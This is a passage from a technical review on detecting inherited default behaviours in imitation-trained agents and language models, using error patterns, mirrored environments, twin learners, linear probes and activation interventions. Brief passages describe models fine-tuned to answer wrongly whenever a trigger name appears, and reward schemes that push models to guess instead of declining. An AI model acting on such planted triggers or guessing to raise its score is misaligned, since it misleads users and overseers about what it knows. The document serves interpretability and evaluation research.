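Kang and colleagues tested the effect of scoring as well as labels. They first taught models to decline some questions, then trained them by reinforcement learning with +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. Declining scored −3 in one version and 0 in the other. A random guess among four letters scores −1.75 on average, which is better than declining in the first version and worse in the second. On unfamiliar questions, the models in the first version increasingly guessed and those in the second increasingly declined.

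Labels can therefore teach a model to guess without any scoring, and scoring can lead a model to guess even after it has learned to decline. Comparing saved copies of a commercial chatbot from before and after each training stage would help identify which of them accounts for its guessing. If guessing appears during supervised fine-tuning and changes little afterwards, it more likely comes from the demonstrations, whereas if it grows during reinforcement learning, it more likely comes from the rewards.

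A cleaner experiment would vary both the labels for unfamiliar questions (true answers or "I don't know") and whether reinforcement learning penalizes declining to answer. Comparing the four models would show whether the effect of the labels persists after reinforcement learning.

The answers a model guesses could also show whether it is guessing to raise its score or has inherited the B-or-C habit. On a question where its knowledge slightly favours A, a model guessing to raise its score should choose A, while one with the inherited habit would still choose B or C.

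## Detecting an inherited default from the pattern of errors

A navigating agent's wrong moves can reveal an inherited default, much as a model's wrong answers to multiple-choice questions can reveal a habit of guessing B or C. If the expert chose "right" whenever the goal was hidden, the agent's wrong moves should go right unusually often when the goal is hidden. No published study seems to have trained an agent on a known default for hidden goals and then looked for that default in its behaviour or activations. The most direct test is still the fine-tuning experiment with "I don't know" labels, which used language models and involved no search. Methods for detecting a default in an agent come from related problems, mainly comparing image classifiers and studying search agents trained with rewards.

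### Two near misses

*GRAIL* (2026) used imitation learning to work out which goal an observed agent is pursuing. In one experiment, several shortest paths led to each goal, but the researchers made the demonstrator always take the same one. It went north and then east to a goal at position (7,1), and east and then south to a goal at (7,7). They recorded ten of these paths per goal. All three of their imitation methods, including one based on behaviour cloning, identified the correct goal every time from 20% to 40% of a path. This suggests that the policies learned the demonstrator's habit. But the demonstrator knew its goal, so the habit only decided between equally short paths, and the score measured how well the methods recognised goals, not how the learner moved.

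The second case comes from *Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (2026), a robotics competition entry. In ordinary demonstrations, the teacher lowered the gripper directly to the object, but when it took over to correct the learner, it first rose to 2 cm above the grasp. One version of the learner then hovered 1.5 to 2 cm above the grasp, where the habits of descending and rising balanced. Hovering accounted for 48 of its 83 failures (58%) in new episodes.

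The paper treats this conflict as a flaw in the corrections, so it was not a planted test. The conflict also differs from a default. The corrections gave the student different labels for situations that looked alike, and the student hovered as a result. The maze program's labels never conflict in this way, so a learner that copies them should move right without hesitating.

### Two meanings of error

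A reviewer has to decide what counts as a wrong move before counting any. By the stricter standard, an action is wrong if an agent with full information would not have chosen it, meaning that it lies outside the set $A^*(s)$ of best actions in state $s$. By the fairer standard, an action is wrong only if a better one was available given what the learner had seen. The best actions after a history $h$ are then

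$$B^*(h) = \arg\max_a Q^*(h, a)$$

where $Q^*(h,a)$ is the average return from taking action $a$ after that history and then acting as well as the learner's view allows.

A small maze in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) shows how the two standards differ. The agent starts between two doors, with gold behind one and a tiger behind the other. It can walk to a door or listen, which reveals where the gold is. The expert already knows, so it takes the shortest path to the gold and never listens, which would waste a step. For a learner that doesn't know, listening first is better as long as meeting the tiger is worse than losing a step. A learner that walks straight to a door and happens to find the gold has made an error only by the second standard.

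Only the second standard, which judges actions by what the learner can see, excludes mistakes that come from unavoidable ignorance. In the corridor, a learner that has copied the expert's default of going right takes nine steps to the right before it discovers that the goal is on the left. All nine are errors when judged with full information, but none are when judged by the learner's view if the goal is equally likely to be on either side. The first standard can therefore reveal a preference even when it is harmless, while the second shows whether the preference does damage.

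A high error count alone is not evidence of an inherited default. In one experiment in *IGDrivSim* (2024), the expert always saw the goal in a 13 by 13 maze, but the learner saw it only within a small field of view. The learner never learned to explore the maze to find the goal. The expert had no default, so the cause was the imitation gap, the difference between what the expert and the learner could see.

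Computing $B^*(h)$ exactly is practical only in small environments. In larger ones, a reviewer can restrict the count to moves that are wrong no matter where the goal is, such as walking into a wall or re-entering a dead end that the learner has already searched. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness* (2026) instead compares a language model's moves with the beliefs about the grid that the researchers decoded from its activations.

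### Counting the default among the wrong actions

The basic procedure needs only a record of the learner's behaviour:

1. Let the learner act in test episodes, and store what it saw and did at each step.
2. Sort the steps by whether the goal was visible. Keep steps where the learner saw the goal earlier but cannot see it now in a separate group.
3. Mark the wrong actions, using the learner's view as the standard.
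4. In each group, calculate the suspected default's share of the wrong actions.
5. Subtract the share for visible goals from the share for unseen goals.

For a default action $d$, the excess is

$$E_d = \frac{n_{\text{unseen}}(d)}{n_{\text{unseen}}} - \frac{n_{\text{visible}}(d)}{n_{\text{visible}}}$$

where each numerator counts the wrong actions that were $d$ and each denominator counts all wrong actions in the group. An invented example for the maze learner might look like this:

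| | Goal unseen | Goal visible |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong moves to the right | 150 | 35 |
| Share to the right | 75% | 35% |

The excess is 40 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 29 to 51 points if the errors are all independent. But an agent that pushes against a wall for 50 steps produces 50 errors from one mistake. If two such episodes supplied 100 of the 150 moves to the right, removing them would leave 50 moves to the right out of 100 errors, and the excess would drop to 15 points. A reviewer should therefore calculate the interval by resampling whole episodes instead of single steps.

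The excess can also miss a default. If a learner goes right in every situation, "right" makes up 100% of its wrong actions in both groups, so the excess is zero. This is the broader bias that could persist after the green square comes into view. An evaluation should therefore report both shares as well as their difference. If each of the four moves is correct equally often and errors fall evenly on the other three, "right" makes up 25% of wrong actions. The 35% in the visible group is somewhat higher, which might mean the default has begun to spread.

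Other conventions lead to different error patterns. If the expert's default is to stay, the learner stands still for long stretches. A memoryless copy of the expert that defaults to moving right steps back and forth at the empty end of the corridor. If the expert could see the goal, the learner moves at random on bare floor, so its wrong moves should split about evenly between left and right.

The count also depends on whether the expert or a learner reached the situations being counted. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of fast drone flight, a cloned policy chose the same manoeuvre as the expert in 98.0% of 5,000 held-out frames from the expert's flights, but in 56.8% of frames that another learner had reached. The expert was "blind" in 3.7% of its own frames and 34% of that learner's. If an expert like this had a default for blind frames, a reviewer would see it in about 185 of 5,000 expert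 frames and about 1,700 of 5,000 learner frames. This is a reason to let the learner act in step 1, even when plenty of expert recordings are available.

### Comparing the learner's errors with the expert's

If a learner has inherited its expert's habits, the two should tend to fail in the same situations. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of this called error consistency. It records only whether each system was right or wrong on each trial, and corrects for the agreement that two unrelated systems would reach by chance:

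$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of trials on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their accuracies. A value of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree.

Suppose the expert and the learner are each right in 80 of 100 maze situations. By chance, they would both be right or both be wrong in $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$ of them. If they agree in this sense on 90%, then $\kappa = 0.22/0.32 \approx 0.69$, and they share 15 errors, compared with the 4 expected by chance.

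Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when the two accuracies are equal, $\kappa$ equals the proportion of responses that one system copied from the other, if its remaining responses are independent. A learner that copied the expert's success or failure on 69% of trials would therefore produce a $\kappa$ of 0.69.

When the accuracies differ, $\kappa$ can be low even if the learner repeats every expert error. Suppose the expert is correct on 95% of trials and the learner on 60%. They can agree on at most 65% of trials and would agree on 59% by chance, so $\kappa$ cannot exceed about 0.15. If the expert is always correct, as a privileged expert may be, $\kappa$ is zero for any learner that makes errors. Klein and colleagues recommend test trials on which the reference system is correct half of the time, because $\kappa$ then equals the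 copied proportion whatever the other system's accuracy. For the maze program, a reviewer could choose situations in which "right" is the correct action half of the time.

The estimate is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. Many published differences between image models were too small to distinguish from chance.

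A further weakness matters more for defaults. If the expert walks right into a wall and the learner walks down into a dead end, error consistency counts this as agreement, because both were wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. For two systems that each name one of $k$ options, its chance level is

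$$p_1 p_2 + \frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{k-1}$$

If an expert and a learner each choose among four moves with 80% accuracy, they would agree by chance about 65.3% of the time. If they made the same wrong move in all 15 of their shared errors, CAPA would be 0.71. If they did so in only 5, it would be 0.42. $\kappa$ is 0.69 in both cases because it doesn't depend on which wrong moves they made. CAPA can also use the probability each system gave to every move, which helps when a learner only slightly prefers the move "right".

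CAPA's chance level is calculated as if wrong answers were spread evenly over the options, but some wrong answers are common to almost all models. In the maze, any agent might turn right into a long open passage, whatever its expert did. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using other models' responses to the same question to estimate how likely each wrong answer is. Learners trained on unrelated experts could provide this kind of baseline for each junction in the maze.

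Even so, shared errors do not prove inheritance. Among the image classifiers that Geirhos and colleagues compared, the highest $\kappa$ was 0.793, between two networks with different architectures, neither of which had learned from the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two language models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Geirhos and colleagues call consistent errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for a shared strategy. A $\kappa$ near zero is therefore good evidence against inheritance if there are enough trials and the accuracies are similar, but a high $\kappa$ is only a reason to investigate further.

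### Mirroring the environment

A preference for "right" may come from the maps. If the test mazes have more open passages on the right, an agent drawn to open floor makes more wrong moves in that direction. A reviewer can check this by mirroring every test maze left to right, including the start and the goal, and running the agent again. The wrong moves will now go mostly left if the agent is drawn to open floor, but still mostly right if it has a habit of choosing the action "right".

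Often both play a part. Take only the wrong moves to the left or right, and let $r$ be the share that went right in the original mazes and $r'$ the share that went right in the reflected ones. If the two influences simply add up, they are

$$\text{habit} = \frac{r + r'}{2} - \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{map} = \frac{r - r'}{2}$$

With $r = 0.75$ and $r' = 0.65$, the habit accounts for 20 percentage points and the maps for 5.

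The reflected mazes must look familiar to the learner. A reflected grid maze usually does, but a reflected photograph of a warehouse contains backward writing, and a network may respond to unfamiliar images by giving its most common output more often. If that output is "right", the test will overstate the habit.

Reflecting the test mazes does not show where a habit came from. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network that sometimes ignores a piece of cheese and heads for the top-right corner. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 region in that corner. In a reflected maze, the network would presumably still go to the top right, as it would if it had inherited that default from an expert.

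To separate the two, a designer can also mirror the training mazes left to right, have the same expert label them from scratch, and train a new learner. If the goals were mostly on the right, the goals and the correct moves are now mostly to the left. A habit of moving right that was caused by the goals' positions, or by the unequal frequency of correct actions, should therefore become a habit of moving left. A habit caused by the maze program's default should stay the same, because the program still returns "right" whenever the goal is hidden.

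However, the mirror test cannot distinguish an inherited default from a bias built into the learner, because such a bias also remains after both reflections. For example, a program that chooses the first action in its list when two have the same probability will favour whichever one the programmer listed first.

### Training twin learners

The most direct test changes only the default. A designer trains two learners with the same initial weights on the same situations, presented in the same order. When the goal is hidden, the first learner's labels are "right" and the second's are "left". All other labels are identical. The learners also have the same architecture, maps and goals, so none of these can explain a difference between them.

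Suppose 75% of the first twin's wrong moves when the goal is hidden are to the right, compared with 20% of the second's. A third learner, trained on random labels when the goal is hidden, provides a baseline. If 30% of its wrong moves are to the right, the inherited default raises the first twin's share by 45 percentage points over what the mazes and network produce on their own.

The twins still differ in how many "right" labels they received, and the extra labels might have made "right" more likely everywhere. A fourth learner can test this if the designer scatters the same number of extra "right" labels over random steps. The fine-tuning experiment with "I don't know" labels used this kind of control. If the first and fourth maze learners behave alike, overall frequency is the more likely explanation. If only the first goes right when the goal is hidden, it has learned both the expert's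 default and when the expert used it.

The twins need to be trained on the same situations. If each expert acted on its own default, one would walk into the right half of the maze and the other into the left, so their recordings would differ in much more than their labels. On-policy labelling has the same problem from the second round onwards, because each twin chooses its own moves and reaches different situations. The designer can avoid this by letting one fixed policy choose every move and having both experts label the situations it reaches.

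One pair of twins is not enough to show that the default has an effect, because the random seed could also produce a preference for "right". The driving networks that differed only in their seed differed in how readily they stopped. If the default had no effect, each additional pair, trained with a new seed, would have an even chance of differing in the predicted direction. All five of five pairs would do so in only one of 32 experiments on average.

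The designer needs several complete training runs and access to the training data for this method. An outside reviewer of a finished robot has neither, and will usually have to rely on error counts and reflected test environments.

### Failure analysis of search agents

Two studies show how researchers analyse the behaviour of search agents. The agents in both studies learned by reinforcement, so they had no expert whose default they could inherit.

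Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021), in *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, trained agents to find an object, such as a chair, in a scanned building they had never seen. The agents had 500 steps and had to stop within one metre of the object. In 300 validation episodes, the main agent failed 125 times. The researchers examined each failure by hand and grouped the failures by what went wrong. The main groups divide roughly into failures to find the goal and failures after it came into view:

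| Failure | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| **Before finding the goal** | |
| Explore | Searched steadily without finding it |
| Plateau | Collided with the same debris again and again |
| Loop | Went round the same places or backtracked |
| Open | Explored an open area without any objects |
| **With the goal in view or nearby** | |
| Detection | Did not notice or reach the visible goal |
| Commitment | Approached the goal but went past it |
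| Last mile | Got stuck close to the goal |

The "plateau" group could easily include both an agent that keeps pushing against the same wall because its default is "right" and an agent trapped by a flaw in the scanned building. Because the groups describe outcomes, a reviewer looking for a default would also need to record which action the agent was repeating. Simple automatic rules, such as more than 50 collisions before the agent enters two new areas, matched the hand sorting in over 80% of cases.

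Ye and colleagues suspected that the "commitment" and "open" failures came from a reward for exploring. They trained another version of the agent that, in the last part of its training, was rewarded only for finding the object. This agent failed in 151 of the 300 episodes, and its most common failure was a new one, giving up early. Changing a suspected cause and sorting the failures again resembles the twin test, except that the change is to the rewards rather than the labels.

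They also trained linear decoders to read from the agent's internal state how much of the goal it had seen so far. The decoders could recover this information, but only imprecisely, which is consistent with failures where an agent sees the goal and then wanders off. A reviewer sorting steps by visibility therefore may not be able to treat a goal the agent saw earlier as known.

Agents can also develop odd habits without an expert to copy. When Ye and colleagues let their agents look up and down, the agents learned to spend most of their steps facing the floor, where they could see fewer distant objects. The researchers suggest that the simpler view made it easier to keep information in memory. If an imitation-trained robot had shown the same habit, a reviewer might well have attributed it to the demonstrator.

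In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) used methods from animal research to study agents in ForageWorld, a simulated grid of 96 by 96 cells with food, water and predators. Each agent sees only 9 by 11 cells at a time. Early in training, the agents stayed still near their starting point for long periods, which the researchers call "fishing". After about 20,000 training iterations, they abruptly began to travel further and explore. During the fishing phase, they would have looked much like learners with a default of "stay". Testing saved copies of the agents from several stages of training can show whether such a habit is temporary.

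The researchers also compared agents with different fields of view. Agents that could see only ahead ended training with rewards similar to the others' but searched differently, often in dense local patterns. Measuring reward alone would not have revealed this difference, just as it does not reveal a default that leaves reward unchanged when goals are evenly split.

To find out how the agents chose which food patch to revisit, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a regression with several features of each patch at once. The agents preferred patches that they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows, and avoided those where they had met more predators. Distance to water made no clear difference. The same technique could improve on simple counts of wrong moves. For the maze learner, a suitable regression would be

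$$\ln \frac{P(\text{right})}{1 - P(\text{right})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 U + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 W + \beta_4 R$$

where each variable is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. $U$ means that the goal is unseen, $G$ that it is visible and the shortest path starts to the right, $W$ that there is a wall on the right, and $R$ that the previous move was "right". A value of 1.1 for $\beta_1$ would mean that hiding the goal triples the odds of moving right when the other conditions are the same.

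The regression includes the last term because a learner that copies its previous action also produces long runs of "right". During such a run, $U$ and $R$ are both 1 at nearly every step, so the regression cannot separate their effects. The most useful steps are the first of each episode, when there is no previous move to copy, and those just after the goal disappears from view while the agent is moving in a direction other than right.

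## Detecting an inherited default from internal activations

Suppose the maze learner passes the green square in a side passage on its left, walks on until the square is out of view, and turns right at the next junction. Its behaviour doesn't show whether its network has lost the square's location. A longer memory might fix the problem if the location is lost, but it won't help if the network still holds the location and the learner turns right anyway.

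Researchers look for such information in a network's activations, the numbers its units output at each step. Their most common tool is a linear probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen variable from those numbers.

### How a linear probe works

To find out whether the network holds the side on which the goal lies, a researcher would go through five steps:

1. Let the finished learner act in many mazes with its weights fixed, and store the activations $h$ of one layer at every step.
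2. Label each step from the simulator's records, with $y = 1$ if the goal is to the learner's left and $y = 0$ if it is to the right.
3. Divide the mazes into a training set and a test set. Dividing single steps instead would put nearly identical neighbouring steps in both sets, and the probe could score well by recognising the maze.
4. Fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ in the formula below.
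5. Measure the probe's predictions on the test mazes, then repeat the procedure for other layers.

$$P(y = 1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

With 256 activations, this probe has 257 adjustable numbers. Fitting them leaves the learner's own weights unchanged.

Accuracy is a poor measure when one answer is rare. If the goal is in view on 5% of steps, a probe that always outputs "hidden" is right 95% of the time. Many studies therefore report the ROC AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random example with the property than to a random example without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to give higher scores to examples without the property.

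The activations should come from episodes in which the learner acts. A privileged expert heads for the goal from the start, so a probe trained on activations from the expert's recordings could decode which side the goal is on from the expert's moves, even if the goal never appeared in any image.

### Controls

A probe may succeed only because the answer is obvious from the learner's input. To check this, a researcher can train the same kind of probe on the raw observation. In one experiment, researchers tried to find and redirect the goals of a small transformer of about 5 million parameters, which they had trained by reinforcement learning to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. Linear probes accurately predicted the agent's likely goals from its activations, but probes on the raw observation did about as well, because the surroundings and inventory usually make the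 next useful step obvious. The researchers concluded that the agent did not linearly represent these goals. However, the result shows only that the probes gave no evidence of such a representation, since a network can also represent something that is obvious from its input.

At the junction, a probe on the learner's activations is compared with a probe on the image it sees there. If the image probe predicts the goal's side, the walls reveal that side, and the test can't show whether the learner remembers it.

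Another control uses a network with the same architecture and random weights. A recurrent network mixes earlier inputs into its current state even before training, so a probe may recover where the square was a few steps ago. If the probe scores 85% on the trained network and 80% on the untrained one, training contributed little to that memory. The trained network still holds the information, though, so a small difference in scores does not mean that the agent goes right because it lacks that information.

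Probes can also memorise their inputs, so Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on random labels. In the maze, a coin toss would assign "left" or "right" to each distinct view, and the view would keep that label wherever it recurred. Any accuracy above chance would then come from memorising views. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. A linear probe with 90% accuracy on the goal's side and 55% on random labels has a selectivity of 35 points. A larger probe might reach 94% and 85%, but its selectivity of only 9 points would make the higher accuracy less convincing.

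### What to probe for

Three variables bear on a default, and each has its own complication:

| Variable | Source of the labels | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the goal is in view | Simulator | The current image already contains the answer |
| Where the goal is | Simulator | Only steps with the goal out of view test memory |
| The expert's next label | The expert, run on the learner's steps | With a default, the label never varies while the goal is hidden |

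For the maze program, the label comes from the default on exactly the steps where the goal is hidden. A probe that decodes either condition also decodes the other, so it can't show that the network represents the default separately from the goal being hidden. An expert that remembers the goal would make the two conditions differ, because it gives informed labels on some steps when the goal is hidden.

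The learner is trained to output the expert's next label, so being able to decode that label from the last layer is expected. It is more informative to find the earliest layer where the label can be decoded and test whether the goal's location can also be decoded there.

### A goal that has gone out of view

A designer can turn the junction into a test by building many mazes like it. In each, the learner passes the green square, loses sight of it, and comes to a fork where left and right look alike. The square is on the left in half the mazes and on the right in the rest. Training the probe requires both halves, but only the mazes with the square on the left test the default, because in the others the default move, right, is also the correct one.

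There are four possible results:

- **The location is decodable and the learner takes the default.** Ignorance cannot explain the move. Either the layers that choose the action do not use the location, or the default outweighs it.
- **The location is decodable and the learner does not take the default.** If it turns towards the square, it has probably used the location. A habit of going left would look the same in these mazes, but the other half of the mazes would expose it.
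- **The location is not decodable and the learner takes the default.** The simplest explanation is that the network has lost the location and the learner is doing what the expert did when the goal was hidden. A linear probe can miss information, however, so this result is weaker evidence of ignorance than a successful probe is of the opposite.
- **The location is not decodable and the learner does not take the default.** If it goes left and right equally often wherever the square is, it has neither the location nor a strong default. If it reliably turns towards the square, its network must hold the location in a form that the probe missed.

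In practice a probe is right in some episodes and wrong in others, so a researcher has to compare rates. Here is an invented result for 200 episodes with the square on the left:

| | Went right | Went left |
|---|---|---|
| Probe gave the correct side (160) | 128 | 32 |
| Probe gave the wrong side (40) | 33 | 7 |

The learner went right in 80% of the episodes where the probe was correct and in about 83% of the others, so having the location made almost no difference. If the probe guesses whenever the location is missing, its 40 wrong answers imply that about 40 of its 160 correct answers were lucky. Even if the learner went right in all 40 of those episodes, it went right in at least 88 others in which its network held the location.

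A learner cloned from the maze program would probably not produce this table. The program's labels never depend on a square seen earlier, so remembering that square never lowers the learner's loss. The probe for the location would therefore probably fail, and the learner would turn right. The location is more likely to be decodable alongside the default when the network gets the information from another source, such as earlier training or a second training objective.

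### Models trained to give wrong answers

Pretraining can give a language model knowledge of the correct answer even if the model is later fine-tuned to give a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Linear probes, especially on the middle layers, could usually recover the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one.

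The researchers deliberately put the errors in the training labels, and these models learned to reproduce them. This supports the idea that imitation can change a network's outputs without erasing the information it represents internally. But the planted errors were wrong answers to questions that had a right answer, whereas a default is the action an expert takes when it lacks information.

### Cloned annotators

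Chandok and Park (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation*, probed agents trained purely by imitation. The expert was a scripted annotator that did nine synthetic tasks, such as marking coloured dots in a stack of images or tracing road networks. It navigated, placed markers, and made and undid mistakes, which affected 10% to 30% of its placements depending on the task. The agents saw the screenshots and clicks so far and predicted the next click.

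In the 3D Exploration task, the annotator rotates a partly hidden object and then clicks one of nine class buttons. The cloned model's loss stopped improving before the model had solved the task, yet a linear probe could decode the object's class with an ROC AUC of 0.93. Chandok and Park conclude that the model had learned the right features but failed to use them for its prediction. The object was in the images, so this failure did not involve a default for missing information.

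They also trained probes to predict whether the next action would be a mistake. The ROC AUC was 0.92 within one task and 0.87 for all nine tasks together. Probes trained on eight tasks and tested on the ninth averaged 0.71, which they take as evidence that the tasks partly share a representation of mistakes. 3D Exploration was again the exception, at 0.29. Mistakes in that task are presses of the wrong class button, while mistakes in the other tasks are mostly misplaced markers.

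The probe may only be detecting that the annotator is about to place a marker, which would be enough to do well if mistakes happen mainly during placements. Suppose all of the mistakes and 30% of the correct actions are placements. A probe that recognises placements perfectly but can't tell good ones from bad would have an ROC AUC of $0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85$. Such a probe could also fail in a task where the mistakes are button clicks. Testing the probe on placements alone would show whether it can tell good ones from bad. A probe for a default needs the same precaution, because steps with a hidden goal may differ from other steps in their walls or in the learner's previous move.

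The cloned model made mistakes less often than the annotator it learned from. In the dot-tracking task, 9.2% of the placements in the training data were mistakes, but the model made errors only 1.0% of the time when it acted. When the researchers put it into a mistaken state, it still chose "undo" almost every time. Rare mistakes can disappear from a learner's behaviour, much as random labelling noise does, but a default would remain.

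The annotator also had a habit of switching a projection view on and off at the start of an episode. The model learned this habit abruptly, very late in training. Testing an early checkpoint could therefore miss a habit that the finished model has.

### Maps inside a language model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, in grid mazes of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells. The model received the whole grid as text, reasoned about it, and chose one move at a time. The goal was always visible, and the model had not learned from a maze expert, so the study is more relevant to the detection method than to inherited defaults.

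The researchers took activations from just before the model began to reason and trained probes to reconstruct the map from them. Each probe took the activations $h$ and the coordinates of one cell as input, and classified the cell as agent, goal, wall or empty. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer of 1,024 units classified about 70% of cells correctly, compared with 20% to 39% for a linear probe. The nonlinear probe labelled the true goal cell correctly in 83% to 99% of cases, but the decoded maps were blurred, with many neighbouring cells also labelled as the goal. When the probe was limited to a single goal cell, it was correct about 80% of the time in the smallest grids and 20% in the largest, where the chosen cell was on average 2.3 steps from the goal.

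Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. The form of their linear probe gives a reason for doubt. For each type of cell $c$, a linear probe with these inputs computes the score

$$z_c = w_c \cdot h + \alpha_c x + \beta_c y + b_c$$

The term $w_c \cdot h$ is the same for every cell in a grid, so it cancels out when the probe compares two cells. The probe's ranking of cells therefore depends only on their coordinates and is the same in every grid. This probe could not locate the goal even if the activations encoded the goal's position perfectly linearly. A separate linear probe for each cell, or one for the goal's row and another for its column, would be a fairer test.

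The researchers checked whether each wrong move would have been right on the decoded map. Depending on the size of the grid, this was true of 42% to 74% of wrong moves, so many errors may come from a faulty map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these matches are coincidence. In mazes without loops, where only one move is best, about 25% of wrong moves would be right on a random map, compared with 37% on the decoded maps. Checking the moves against maps decoded from other grids would give a proper baseline. The same check could sort the maze learner's errors, since a move to the right has a different explanation when the decoded map also has the goal on the right.

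After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the maps decoded by the probes fell from 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of decoding the next move rose from 40% to 54%. A researcher who probed only the later activations might wrongly conclude that the model had never encoded the goal's location.

The model also had a habit that looks inherited. In one set of mazes, the researchers placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of episodes, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. In an open grid, about half of all possible moves lead towards any given object, so 75% is less far above chance than it seems. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the model took the key in 67% of episodes. Arghal and colleagues suspect the habit comes from an association learned in training, since games usually reward collecting keys, but they did not trace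 it to any training data.

### Subgoals that the learner never sees

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025), the learner was not given the goal. In a 7 by 7 grid with eight coloured cells, an expert knew the order in which to visit them and followed shortest paths. A six-layer transformer learned to predict the expert's moves from recordings that included the positions of all the cells but never the order, so it could infer the current target only from the expert's path so far.

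The researchers grouped the colours into four subgoals and trained linear probes to decode the current one. Accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle of the network. If the four subgoals were equally common, guessing would give 25%. The probes' confidence rose as the expert moved and its path ruled out other targets, so part of the remaining error comes from steps when the target could not be determined from what the learner had seen.

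Training the network to predict the next observation as well helped it develop usable subgoal representations. When this second objective had very little weight, some networks failed completely to develop them, although the researchers suspect that this is specific to their environment. The failures fit the expectation that a learner keeps information about a goal only if some part of its training rewards keeping it.

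These results show that a cloned network can represent a hidden goal, but this expert had no default. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, examined an agent that developed a fixed first guess. In their game, the agent drops shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules, and no move satisfies both. The agent cannot know which rule applies before its first move. It often acts on the same rule first and switches if the game rejects its move.

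Tan and colleagues analysed the agent with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations using many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active mainly when the agent put a circle into bucket 1 at the start of an episode, a move that succeeded about half the time. This feature seems to mark the agent's default guess. However, they also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's action scores, which favours features that match actions, and they did not test how changing the feature would affect the agent.

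The guess probably did not come from an expert either. The agent first learned to imitate moves from a script, but the labels were moves that the hidden rule had accepted, so they varied with the rule. It then trained with reinforcement learning, where either first guess earns the same reward on average. Finding an internal marker for a default therefore does not show that the agent inherited it.

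### Why decoding does not show use

A policy can ignore information that a probe decodes perfectly. Suppose the last layer prefers "right" to "left" by the amount $v \cdot h + c$, and a probe reads the goal's side along the direction $w$. Moving the activations by $\alpha w$ changes the preference by

$$v \cdot (h + \alpha w) - v \cdot h = \alpha\,(v \cdot w)$$

If $v$ and $w$ are at right angles, the change is zero, and the probe's direction has no effect on the choice. The calculation is more complicated for earlier layers, because later layers can transform the activations before they reach the output.

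To find out what the policy uses, researchers change its activations and observe how it behaves. Ablation removes a signal, for instance by replacing it with its average or random values. Resampling replaces it with values from another episode. Steering adds a vector meant to push the network towards a particular state.

Kobayashi and colleagues steered their networks with a linear update, $h \leftarrow h + U h$, training one matrix $U$ for each subgoal while the rest of the network stayed fixed. When they switched these controllers on in the right order, the network completed sequences of twelve colours, although it had trained on sequences of six. The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, while probes could decode the subgoal from the middle to the end, so the best layer for reading a goal is not always the best one for changing it. The controllers also learned from expert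 moves, so their success does not prove that they acted on the signal the probes found.

A less supervised version only partly worked. In a task with a simulated four-legged robot, the researchers inserted a learned code for "go to blue" partway through an episode. The robot then reached blue in 36% of attempts, up from 23%.

### Interventions on agents trained with rewards

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* reports the most detailed interventions, on the agent that sometimes ignores the cheese and heads for the top-right corner. About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 of 128 channels whose activity followed the cheese's position, and they replaced that activity with values from other mazes. This changed the agent's preferred move at the fork between cheese and corner in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other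 maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the choice mostly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

Raising one activation in a single channel, out of 32,768 activations in that layer, often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. Editing all 11 channels steered it slightly better, and moving the cheese worked better still, so the network must have other routes for the same information.

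Some of the interventions failed. The researchers built a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a "top-right vector" drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not weaken the agent's tendency to go there. If a researcher had tried only subtraction, the top-right vector would have seemed unrelated to the corner.

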